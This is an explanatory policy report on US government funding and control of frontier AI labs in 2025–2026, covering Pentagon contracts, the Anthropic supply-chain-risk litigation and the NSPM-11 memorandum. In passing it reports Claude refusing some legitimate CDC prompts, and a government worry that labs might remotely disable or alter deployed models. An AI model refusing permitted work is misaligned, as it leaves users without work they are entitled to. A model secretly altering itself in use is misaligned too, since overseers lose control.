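# Government involvement in frontier AI development: the evidence for covert funding and the case for a Manhattan Project-style programme

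## What would it mean for a government to fund or direct an AI lab in secret?

Governments are involved in frontier AI development when they pay for, test, restrict or steer the work of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In the United States, private firms build nearly all of these systems, mostly with private capital. People disagree about whether the military and the intelligence agencies already secretly fund or control these firms. They also disagree about whether the government should build the most advanced AI itself, in a central programme like the one that made the atomic bomb. Such a programme would aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, or at superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field.

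### Frontier labs and what they spend

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The research institute Epoch AI tracks five of the largest in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Training a model means adjusting a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is one reason security officials care how the labs guard them.

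Labs spend most of their money on compute, the processing power they need to train models and run them for customers. How much compute a lab has depends on its chips, electricity and time. Anthropic offers the clearest view of the costs, because it filed publicly to sell shares in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Its operating loss was $693 million, so compute made up a little over half of its operating costs.

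That bill already includes most of the electricity, because labs tend to rent chips and power together as data-centre capacity. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Anthropic had signed long-term commitments worth more than $417 billion, which covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity, about what three or four large nuclear reactors produce. Staff cost much less. Epoch AI estimates in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that from August to December 2025 OpenAI spent about $4 billion on running its models and $1 billion on staff. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, compute took roughly 60% of spending and staff took 15% and 23% respectively, according to figures for 2025 that Epoch AI took from their share-sale documents.

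A hidden payment would now have to be very large to make much difference to Anthropic's finances. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. To cover a tenth of the company's computing costs for the first half of 2026, an agency would have had to give it about $900 million. By the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $132 billion, as the commentator Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A smaller sum could still buy access or goodwill, and would have made much more difference when the labs were small.

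### The agencies

The national security agencies in this report are the defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons laboratories. The two intelligence agencies that come up most are the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources and carries out most of the country's secret operations abroad. The weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the Department of Energy and have long run some of the world's largest supercomputers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, tests AI labs' models under voluntary agreements.

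### Seven forms of involvement

A state can have a hand in a lab without owning any of it. In rough order of strength, it can act as:

1. A customer, which buys a finished product, as the Pentagon did when it signed contracts with several labs in 2025.
2. A research funder, which pays for work before there is a product to buy. India's government does this when it gives domestic developers public money and compute through its IndiaAI Mission, a scheme that Kalash (2026) describes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*
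3. An investor, which takes a share of the company. The US government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, a deal listed in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.
4. A tester with early access, which runs a model before the public can. A White House order of June 2026 invites labs to give officials this access for 30 days, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*
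5. A regulator, which sets rules for every firm of a given kind. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters.
6. A director, which decides what a particular lab builds, releases or withholds. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for every customer until the department relented.
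7. An owner. Los Alamos is the standing example: the government owns the laboratory and hires a contractor to run it.

Nationalisation, a word people use loosely in this debate, means that the state takes ownership or effective control of a private company. It covers the last item on the list and the strongest versions of the sixth.

The order is only rough because funding does not always bring control, and a shareholder may have no say in how a company is run. Kalash, who favours small public stakes in AI companies, wants a separate fund to hold them, with voting rights capped or suspended, so that the government cannot use the stakes to steer the firms. The libertarian Cato Institute counted 41 companies in which the second Trump administration had acquired stakes, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed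 handing over a 5% stake.

A government can gain considerable control over a product just by being a customer. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, tells the security agencies what to demand of AI suppliers. Its central demand, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, is that no company may disable, degrade or materially alter a system in government use without official approval, on pain of losing the contract. The Commerce Department paid Anthropic nothing when it restricted Fable 5 through an export rule, which was in effect a decision about one company's products. So "direction" has to mean the power to decide what a lab builds, releases or withholds, whether or not money changes hands.

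Other countries combine these forms of involvement differently. China's government can shape its AI companies through model registration, procurement, the allocation of compute and informal guidance, a mixture that The Cairo Review calls "state steering". An official there may regulate a company, buy from it and direct it at once, so formally seizing the company would give the government little extra control. The Gulf states build AI with money from their sovereign wealth funds, so they start out as investors.

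### Three degrees of openness

Each form can also be more or less visible. In an announced relationship, the public knows who the parties are and broadly what they do together. In an acknowledged relationship with secret content, the public knows little more than that it exists. In a hidden relationship, outsiders do not know that it exists or are wrong about who is behind it. A classified contract, one whose existence, value or content the law keeps out of public records, can be acknowledged or hidden, depending on which of those facts is secret.

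The announced versions are in the list above. The other two would look something like this:

| The state as | Acknowledged, with secret content | Hidden altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The lab confirms a defence contract but not the tasks or the price | An agency buys through a reseller that conceals the real user |
| Research funder | The grant is public and the findings are classified | A foundation passes on agency money as its own |
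| Investor | The fund is known and its terms are not | A shell company holds shares for an agency |
| Tester | The lab confirms early access; the tests and results stay classified | Officials use an unreleased model and nobody mentions it |
| Regulator | An order is public and the reasons for it are not | An order forbids the company to reveal that it exists |
| Director | Officials admit to a say over releases but not to particular decisions | The lab shelves a model on instructions and cites commercial reasons |
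| Owner | The facility is known and its work is classified | A front company owns the lab |

The middle column is full of real cases. Testing under the June order uses classified benchmarking. The restriction on Fable 5 was public, but the government gave no evidence for its belief that somebody had found a way around the model's safeguards. Much talk of secret government control treats cases like these as if they belonged in the right-hand column. That inference is weak because agencies keep quiet about how they use almost every tool they buy, so one would expect roughly the same silence about a model with or without a hidden payment.

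Some entries in the right-hand column would also be harder to carry out than others. A concealed purchase might require a few people at an agency and a reseller to stay silent, whereas a concealed owner would have to escape detection by auditors, tax authorities and the other shareholders every year.

### "Covert" in law and in ordinary speech

US law defines "covert action" narrowly, as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" where the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged (50 U.S.C. 3093). The definition excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, as well as traditional counterintelligence, diplomatic, military and law-enforcement work. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that Congress drew these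 lines largely to settle which of its committees oversee which secret activities.

If an agency secretly paid a company in San Francisco for a better model to analyse intercepts, the payment would probably fall outside the definition, because its purpose would be to gather intelligence rather than to change conditions in another country. If the agency meant the lab's products to sway a foreign election, the definition would apply, and the president would have to sign a written "finding" that names every agency allowed to fund the operation. The same section forbids covert action intended to influence political processes, public opinion, policies or media in the United States.

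Even if a payment falls outside the definition, the next section of the Code (50 U.S.C. 3094) allows intelligence agencies to spend appropriated money on intelligence work only if Congress has specifically authorised it or, in certain cases, if the agency has notified the relevant committees. A lawful secret payment would therefore be hidden from the public, but at least some members of Congress could learn of it.

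Covert funding, in the ordinary sense, means that a state body pays a company and someone deliberately hides the payment or its true source from the public. It may be legal or illegal, and it need not involve events abroad.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that "the government is behind the AI companies" can mean three different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another or even count against it.

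The first claim is that agencies secretly fund the labs. A payment record or sworn testimony tracing agency money into a lab under another name would confirm it, and an audit matching every large investor and customer to an independent source of funds would refute it. Published accounts provide only some of this information. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon and Google, which collect customers' payments on its behalf, and an agency among those customers need not be named in the company's publications. But it would be a stretch to say that an agency is secretly funding a lab if it only pays the going rate for what it uses.

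The second is that agencies secretly direct the labs. An order or an insider's testimony would confirm this if it showed that a lab built or shelved a model on official instructions while telling the public something else. Evidence that the labs make such decisions freely, and sometimes defy officials despite serious consequences, would count against it, though no such record could cover every decision. At least one lab has defied officials. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, on lethal autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. That is hard to reconcile with secret control of Anthropic at the time, but we can infer little from it about the other labs. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to new models and constant consultation around launches. Whether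 an unwritten expectation like this amounts to direction depends on what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

The third claim is that agencies run their own project and that it is ahead of the labs. A model or a feat such as a cyberattack would confirm this if it was beyond any lab's ability and traceable to a state facility. An inventory of the world's advanced chips would refute it if too few were unaccounted for to run a hidden project of that size. No such inventory is public, and existing estimates leave ample compute that a hidden project could in theory be using. Epoch AI finds in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that the five best-resourced developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although smaller AI companies are more likely than a secret laboratory to have much of the rest.

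The agencies' actions are better evidence. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a major buyer of AI that private firms designed and that it "cannot replicate". His word is not conclusive, because a former official could hardly reveal a classified project if he knew of one, but he did not have to volunteer the opposite either. Press reports that the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks also suggest that the agency has no better model of its own, since it would then have had less need of Mythos. But the same reports are also consistent with the first claim, which is why the three claims should not be treated as one.

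All three are claims about what has already happened, and documents or witnesses could in principle settle them. A Manhattan Project-style programme is a proposal for a large state-led effort to build AGI or superintelligence with public money, central direction and secrecy. A publicly acknowledged version would have a name and a budget that Congress voted on, even if the work stayed classified. Whether governments have secretly funded AI labs is a separate question from whether a government should build AGI. The case for such a programme depends on whether a state could build something the companies cannot, and on whether the world would be safer if it did.

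## What do national security agencies openly pay frontier labs for?

The best-documented payments come from the Pentagon. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which brings AI into the armed forces, announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, for combat, intelligence and office work. Anthropic's agreement runs for two years. OpenAI's began a month before the others and was set to run for one year, but the Pentagon later extended it to two.

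Each award is a prototype other transaction agreement, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and development without following all the rules for ordinary contracts. Although the Pentagon paid from its research budget, it was closer to a customer than a research funder, because the companies had already built their models and were adapting them to military work.

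OpenAI described the work in milder terms than the Pentagon did. Its announcement mentioned health care for service members, data on programmes and purchasing, and cyber defence, while the Pentagon's notice for the same contract referred to "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

### Ceilings and obligations

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The government commits money by "obligating" it, which means taking on a legal duty to pay it later. When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it obligated $1,999,998, or 1% of the ceiling. Large headline values are common in Pentagon technology contracts, and Breaking Defense (2025) noted that some spread the money over as long as a decade.

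Nine months later, HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract data, still listed about $2.0 million as obligated to OpenAI in a record last modified on 31 March 2026. The contract's potential value had risen by one dollar. An older HigherGov record, from August 2025, lists the same $1,999,998 for Anthropic.

EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reproduces a notice of an award on identical terms to AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, which the CDAO's announcement does not name. xAI probably signed through this company, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their own entries and Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, announced Google's award in the name of Google Public Sector. If so, even an openly announced contract can appear in the public record under a name that few people would connect with a lab.

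The $2 million is not a reliable total for what OpenAI has received. The Pentagon and OpenAI widened their agreement in February 2026, but the record from the end of March shows no matching money. The extra work may have come with no new funds, the funds may not yet have reached the public data, or the Pentagon may have paid from an account that public records leave out. OpenAI also has other contracts. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks, committed $3.5 million to it for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. The contract's product code is for education services, so this apparently means lessons for staff. The $3.5 million is more than the Pentagon had visibly committed to OpenAI's $200 million contract.

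### Inside the agreements

Until September 2026, outsiders knew little about what the companies had promised in return. When OpenAI defended a new Pentagon deal earlier that year, it published only excerpts of the contract, and neither side would release the full text (The Intercept, 2026). The Intercept then obtained more than 400 pages through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The pages come from the four 2025 agreements and their later amendments, and much of the material is heavily redacted.

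All four agreements provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief it on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. In return, the Pentagon may give them test datasets built around military uses, its plans for future AI adoption, and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces. Google also agreed to give officials classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a simulated crisis.

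The companies must also give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks their next models might bring, so that new capabilities do not take it by surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She thinks the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that serve the labs' interests, such as an AI arms race. Her objection seems right, since a company that warns of an arms race is also giving the Pentagon a reason to buy its products. But the labs see their unreleased models before anyone else, so the Pentagon would struggle to get the same warning elsewhere. It would do better to have someone independent check the forecasts than to go without them.

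Two phrases in the contracts are more relevant to the question of secret control. The Pentagon's briefings are meant to "inform development / release of technologies", and the exchange as a whole is meant to allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. So the Pentagon hoped to influence what the labs build and when they release it, but nothing in the published text gives it the power to decide either. A lab may well change its plans after a threat briefing, as it might after a meeting with any large customer, and it remains free to ignore the advice.

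The information could be worth more to a lab than the money. A company cannot easily buy a dataset built around real military problems, and regular contact with officials helps it win the next contract.

As the work went on, the Pentagon added items to the list of what it was buying, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 is more readable. Under it, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help staff install and use the system. They can go to "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components", which include headquarters that run wars. This is an unusually close arrangement for a software supplier, although defence contractors have long sent technicians with their equipment.

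The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the same amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI. Those companies may still have oversight terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks, where one would expect to find such terms.

### The clause on refusals

Commercial AI models refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), which reports on the lawsuit, describes a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates" for the military.

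OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this was a draft that the government released by mistake. OpenAI's spokesman says the Pentagon proposed the wording, the company rejected it, and the signed contract does not contain it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also says that the company was and remains unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

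Some facts cast doubt on this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the signed version was the one with the clause. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

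A mix-up is plausible, since two versions of an amendment can carry the same number. The signed text would settle the matter, and outsiders should probably remain undecided until the government produces it. In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for the change. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company refused a change that an important customer cared about, which is some evidence that the Pentagon doesn't dictate to OpenAI.

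### Other routes into the agencies

Agencies also reach the labs' models through other companies. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes Claude's wide use in the Pentagon to Anthropic's agreement to integrate it with software from Palantir, a data-analysis firm approved for classified work. The Pentagon separately used Claude to analyse imagery and other intelligence data. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* traces most of Claude's classified use to Maven, Palantir's platform for military data. OpenAI's models had a similar route through Microsoft. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reports that Microsoft's cloud service was approved for the highest level of classified work before OpenAI had its own Pentagon contract. Amazon and Oracle also provide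 secure clouds in which the military can run models.

In these arrangements, the agency may pay Palantir or Microsoft, which then pays the lab. The lab's name can be missing from the contract record even when nobody is hiding anything, so adding up the labs' direct contracts understates what agencies spend on the labs' models. No public source gives the size of the shortfall.

The nuclear weapons laboratories also work with frontier labs. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from Livermore and Sandia also use. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees these laboratories, on a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

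In 2026 the Pentagon moved from prototypes to regular use. OpenAI agreed in February to deploy its models on classified networks. Google followed in April with a deal for "all lawful use" of Gemini and reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that had yet to release a model. It did not disclose what it was paying any of them. Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that, according to an official, some of the formal contracts were still to come.

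The Pentagon runs GenAI.mil for everyday unclassified work. The portal is meant for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was also due to be added, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon ended that plan.

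Some of the openly announced prices are so low that the labs must have been subsidising the government's use. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). A month later, xAI offered a lower price of $0.42 per agency (GSA, 2025). A more recent agreement, which GSA describes as stable pricing, charges agencies for ChatGPT by usage, at a discount, for more than two years. Presumably the labs accepted losses at first because they expected agencies to get used to the products and pay more later.

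### How the contracts compare with the labs' revenue

If the Pentagon spent each contract up to its ceiling of $200 million over two years, each would bring in $100 million a year. That is about 0.5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which was over $20 billion, and about 1.1% of Anthropic's, which was about $9 billion. Annualised revenue is roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve.

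Annualised figures overstate what a fast-growing company earned over the year. Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Of that, $100 million is 2.2%, and the $2 million on record is about 0.04%.

Comparing the contract with Anthropic's costs is more informative, because the suspicion is that agencies fund the models' development. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, or $20 million a day, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The full $200 million would have covered ten days of that spending, and the $2 million that the Pentagon had visibly committed less than two and a half hours. Anthropic then lost the contract over its dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) judged the cancellation "not a huge blow" to a company that reportedly expected revenue of at least $18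 billion that year.

The award would have mattered far more to Anthropic if it had come earlier. An extra $100 million a year would have been more than twice the company's 2023 revenue of $41 million and about a quarter of its 2024 revenue of $386 million. But the award came in July 2025, after Anthropic had taken in $1.16 billion in the first half of that year. Anthropic's head of public sector said in the company's announcement that its first federal deployments date from before the middle of 2024. Whatever agencies paid for those deployments is part of the $386 million Anthropic earned from all its customers that year.

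### What the share prospectuses add

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose where its money comes from and can be sued if it misleads investors. Two of the labs, or their owners, have published a prospectus.

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, published its prospectus in May. About one-fifth of its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion came from US government agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That is about $3.7 billion, far more than any AI contract described above, but the government work in the prospectus is mostly in space. SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 larger national security missions of 2025 and all five American flights to the International Space Station, and it sells the military a satellite network called Starshield. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports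 that SpaceX's AI unit, which includes the social network X, took in only $818 million from all customers in the first quarter of 2026.

SpaceX can spend what it earns from rockets on training Grok, so in a loose sense taxpayers help to pay for xAI. But the agencies received launches for their money, and they paid far less than SpaceX spends on AI. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, SpaceX put $7.72 billion of capital spending into AI in the first quarter of 2026 alone. That is about twice what the government paid it for everything in 2025, and SpaceX had to cover the cost of the government's launches out of that revenue.

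Anthropic says government contracts make up less than 1% of its annual revenue. That is under $46 million for 2025, well below the $100 million a year that the ceiling seemed to imply. Zvi puts revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 at $35 billion, so the same percentage would allow up to $350 million. The percentage may leave out what agencies spend on Claude through Palantir or a cloud company. No single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which limits what one agency could have paid under its own name, though several buyers acting for the same agency would count separately.

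OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for investors. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed confidentially for a share sale in 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, has been listed since 2004, but it does not separate government from commercial customers when it reports on its cloud business.

In the public record, agencies buy the labs' products and work closely with their staff. The record contains no payment for the labs' core work of training general-purpose models. The closest item is the "iterative refinement" in the 2025 agreements. The government has redacted some of what it bought under those agreements, but the $200 million ceiling still applies to the redacted items. An agency could not have hidden the cost of a frontier model there, because $200 million would not have paid for two weeks of Anthropic's computing in 2025. The classified-network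 deals of 2026 are harder to judge because the Pentagon has not published a price or a ceiling for most of them.

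## How far can the US government tell frontier labs what to do?

Under its 2025 contracts, the Pentagon could advise labs on what to build and release but could not decide for them. The government has stronger tools in procurement law, emergency powers and export controls. In 2026 it used or threatened to use all of these against Anthropic, and the lawsuits that followed made months of private emails public.

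### The terms Anthropic refused

Like any buyer, an agency can insist on its own contract terms and go elsewhere if the supplier refuses. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. They later had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers, which permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's version of the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

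Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the company could not see what officials typed into the model. The limits did not seem to worry the Pentagon, whose security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in all the department's AI contracts on 9 January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

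Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without supervision, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If so, the Pentagon had a sensible reason to want the limits removed, because commanders don't want to wait for a supplier's permission. But it could also have bought from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised these concerns.

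He ended that meeting with an ultimatum. If Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

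### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry to meet military needs. Under the Act, the government can make a company accept an order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders, and a company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. The government can also allocate scarce materials and facilities, finance new production and demand information from firms. The Biden administration based its 2023 reporting rule on this last power.

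It is unsettled how much control the Act gives the government over an AI model. The government's legal case would be strongest if it demanded something the company already sells, such as priority access to Claude on the usual terms. Commerce Department regulations normally allow a company to reject an order for a product it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied to an order for Claude without limits. But the department can override these exceptions, so Anthropic might still have had to fill the order.

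If the Pentagon had only had the two clauses removed, the model itself would have stayed the same. But Claude also refuses some tasks because of how Anthropic trained it, and to remove those refusals the government would have had to make the company train a different model. That would be the strongest form of government direction, and there is no publicly known case of the US government doing it to a frontier lab.

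Hegseth never carried out the threat. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the threat undermined what he did next, because he had been ready to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts. An email from Michael to Amodei is harder to explain. On 4 March, the day after the Pentagon formally designated the company, Michael wrote of their contract talks, "I think we are very close here."

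### The supply chain designations

President Trump acted before the deadline. In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

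Agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury and the government's personnel office stopped using Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration ordered Anthropic to stop work. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about staying associated with it. Anthropic sells little to the government directly, but so many of its customers also work for the Pentagon that it estimated the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

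The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws that send challenges to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, extract data from or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
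| Which court ruled | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld by two judges to one (25 September 2026) |

Lin suspended the first designation and the two social media orders on 26 March. Her final ruling in August was based largely on the weakness of the government's evidence. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the outcome. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it.

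The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this implausible too, after years in which no agency had recorded such a concern. Michael's memo had also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the higher risk. Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated matters.

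Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called it a major legal victory for Anthropic. The Pentagon was already winding down its use of Claude and meant to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. In early September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. This was correct, because the second designation was still in force.

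In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend that designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority found Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude under the second law by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

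The majority also relied on Claude's refusal in 2025 to answer some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. This is weak evidence about military systems, because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The judges' stronger argument was that Anthropic trains the model and could supply altered updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that this was enough for the court even though the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with an installed model.

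The decision could affect other labs, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A lab that wants defence work has a strong reason to comply. But the penalty is exclusion from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, so a lab that doesn't need that business can still refuse.

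Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse (2026)) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

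### The June memorandum

While both cases were pending, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, instructs agencies rather than companies, so it binds a lab only through what the agencies buy.

The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". An agency that can switch from Claude to Gemini or ChatGPT is less affected if one lab refuses, so it can negotiate more firmly and has less need to order any lab to cooperate.

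The memorandum bans disabling or altering systems in government use, and requires agencies to rule out even the ability to do so "through contractual clauses or other means". This may add little for models installed on military networks, given the evidence in California that Anthropic could not access them. It would matter more for a model that runs on a lab's own servers, because the lab could switch it off.

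As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. The memorandum does not define a pattern, so a lab cannot tell in advance how many disagreements would lead agencies to end its contracts. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

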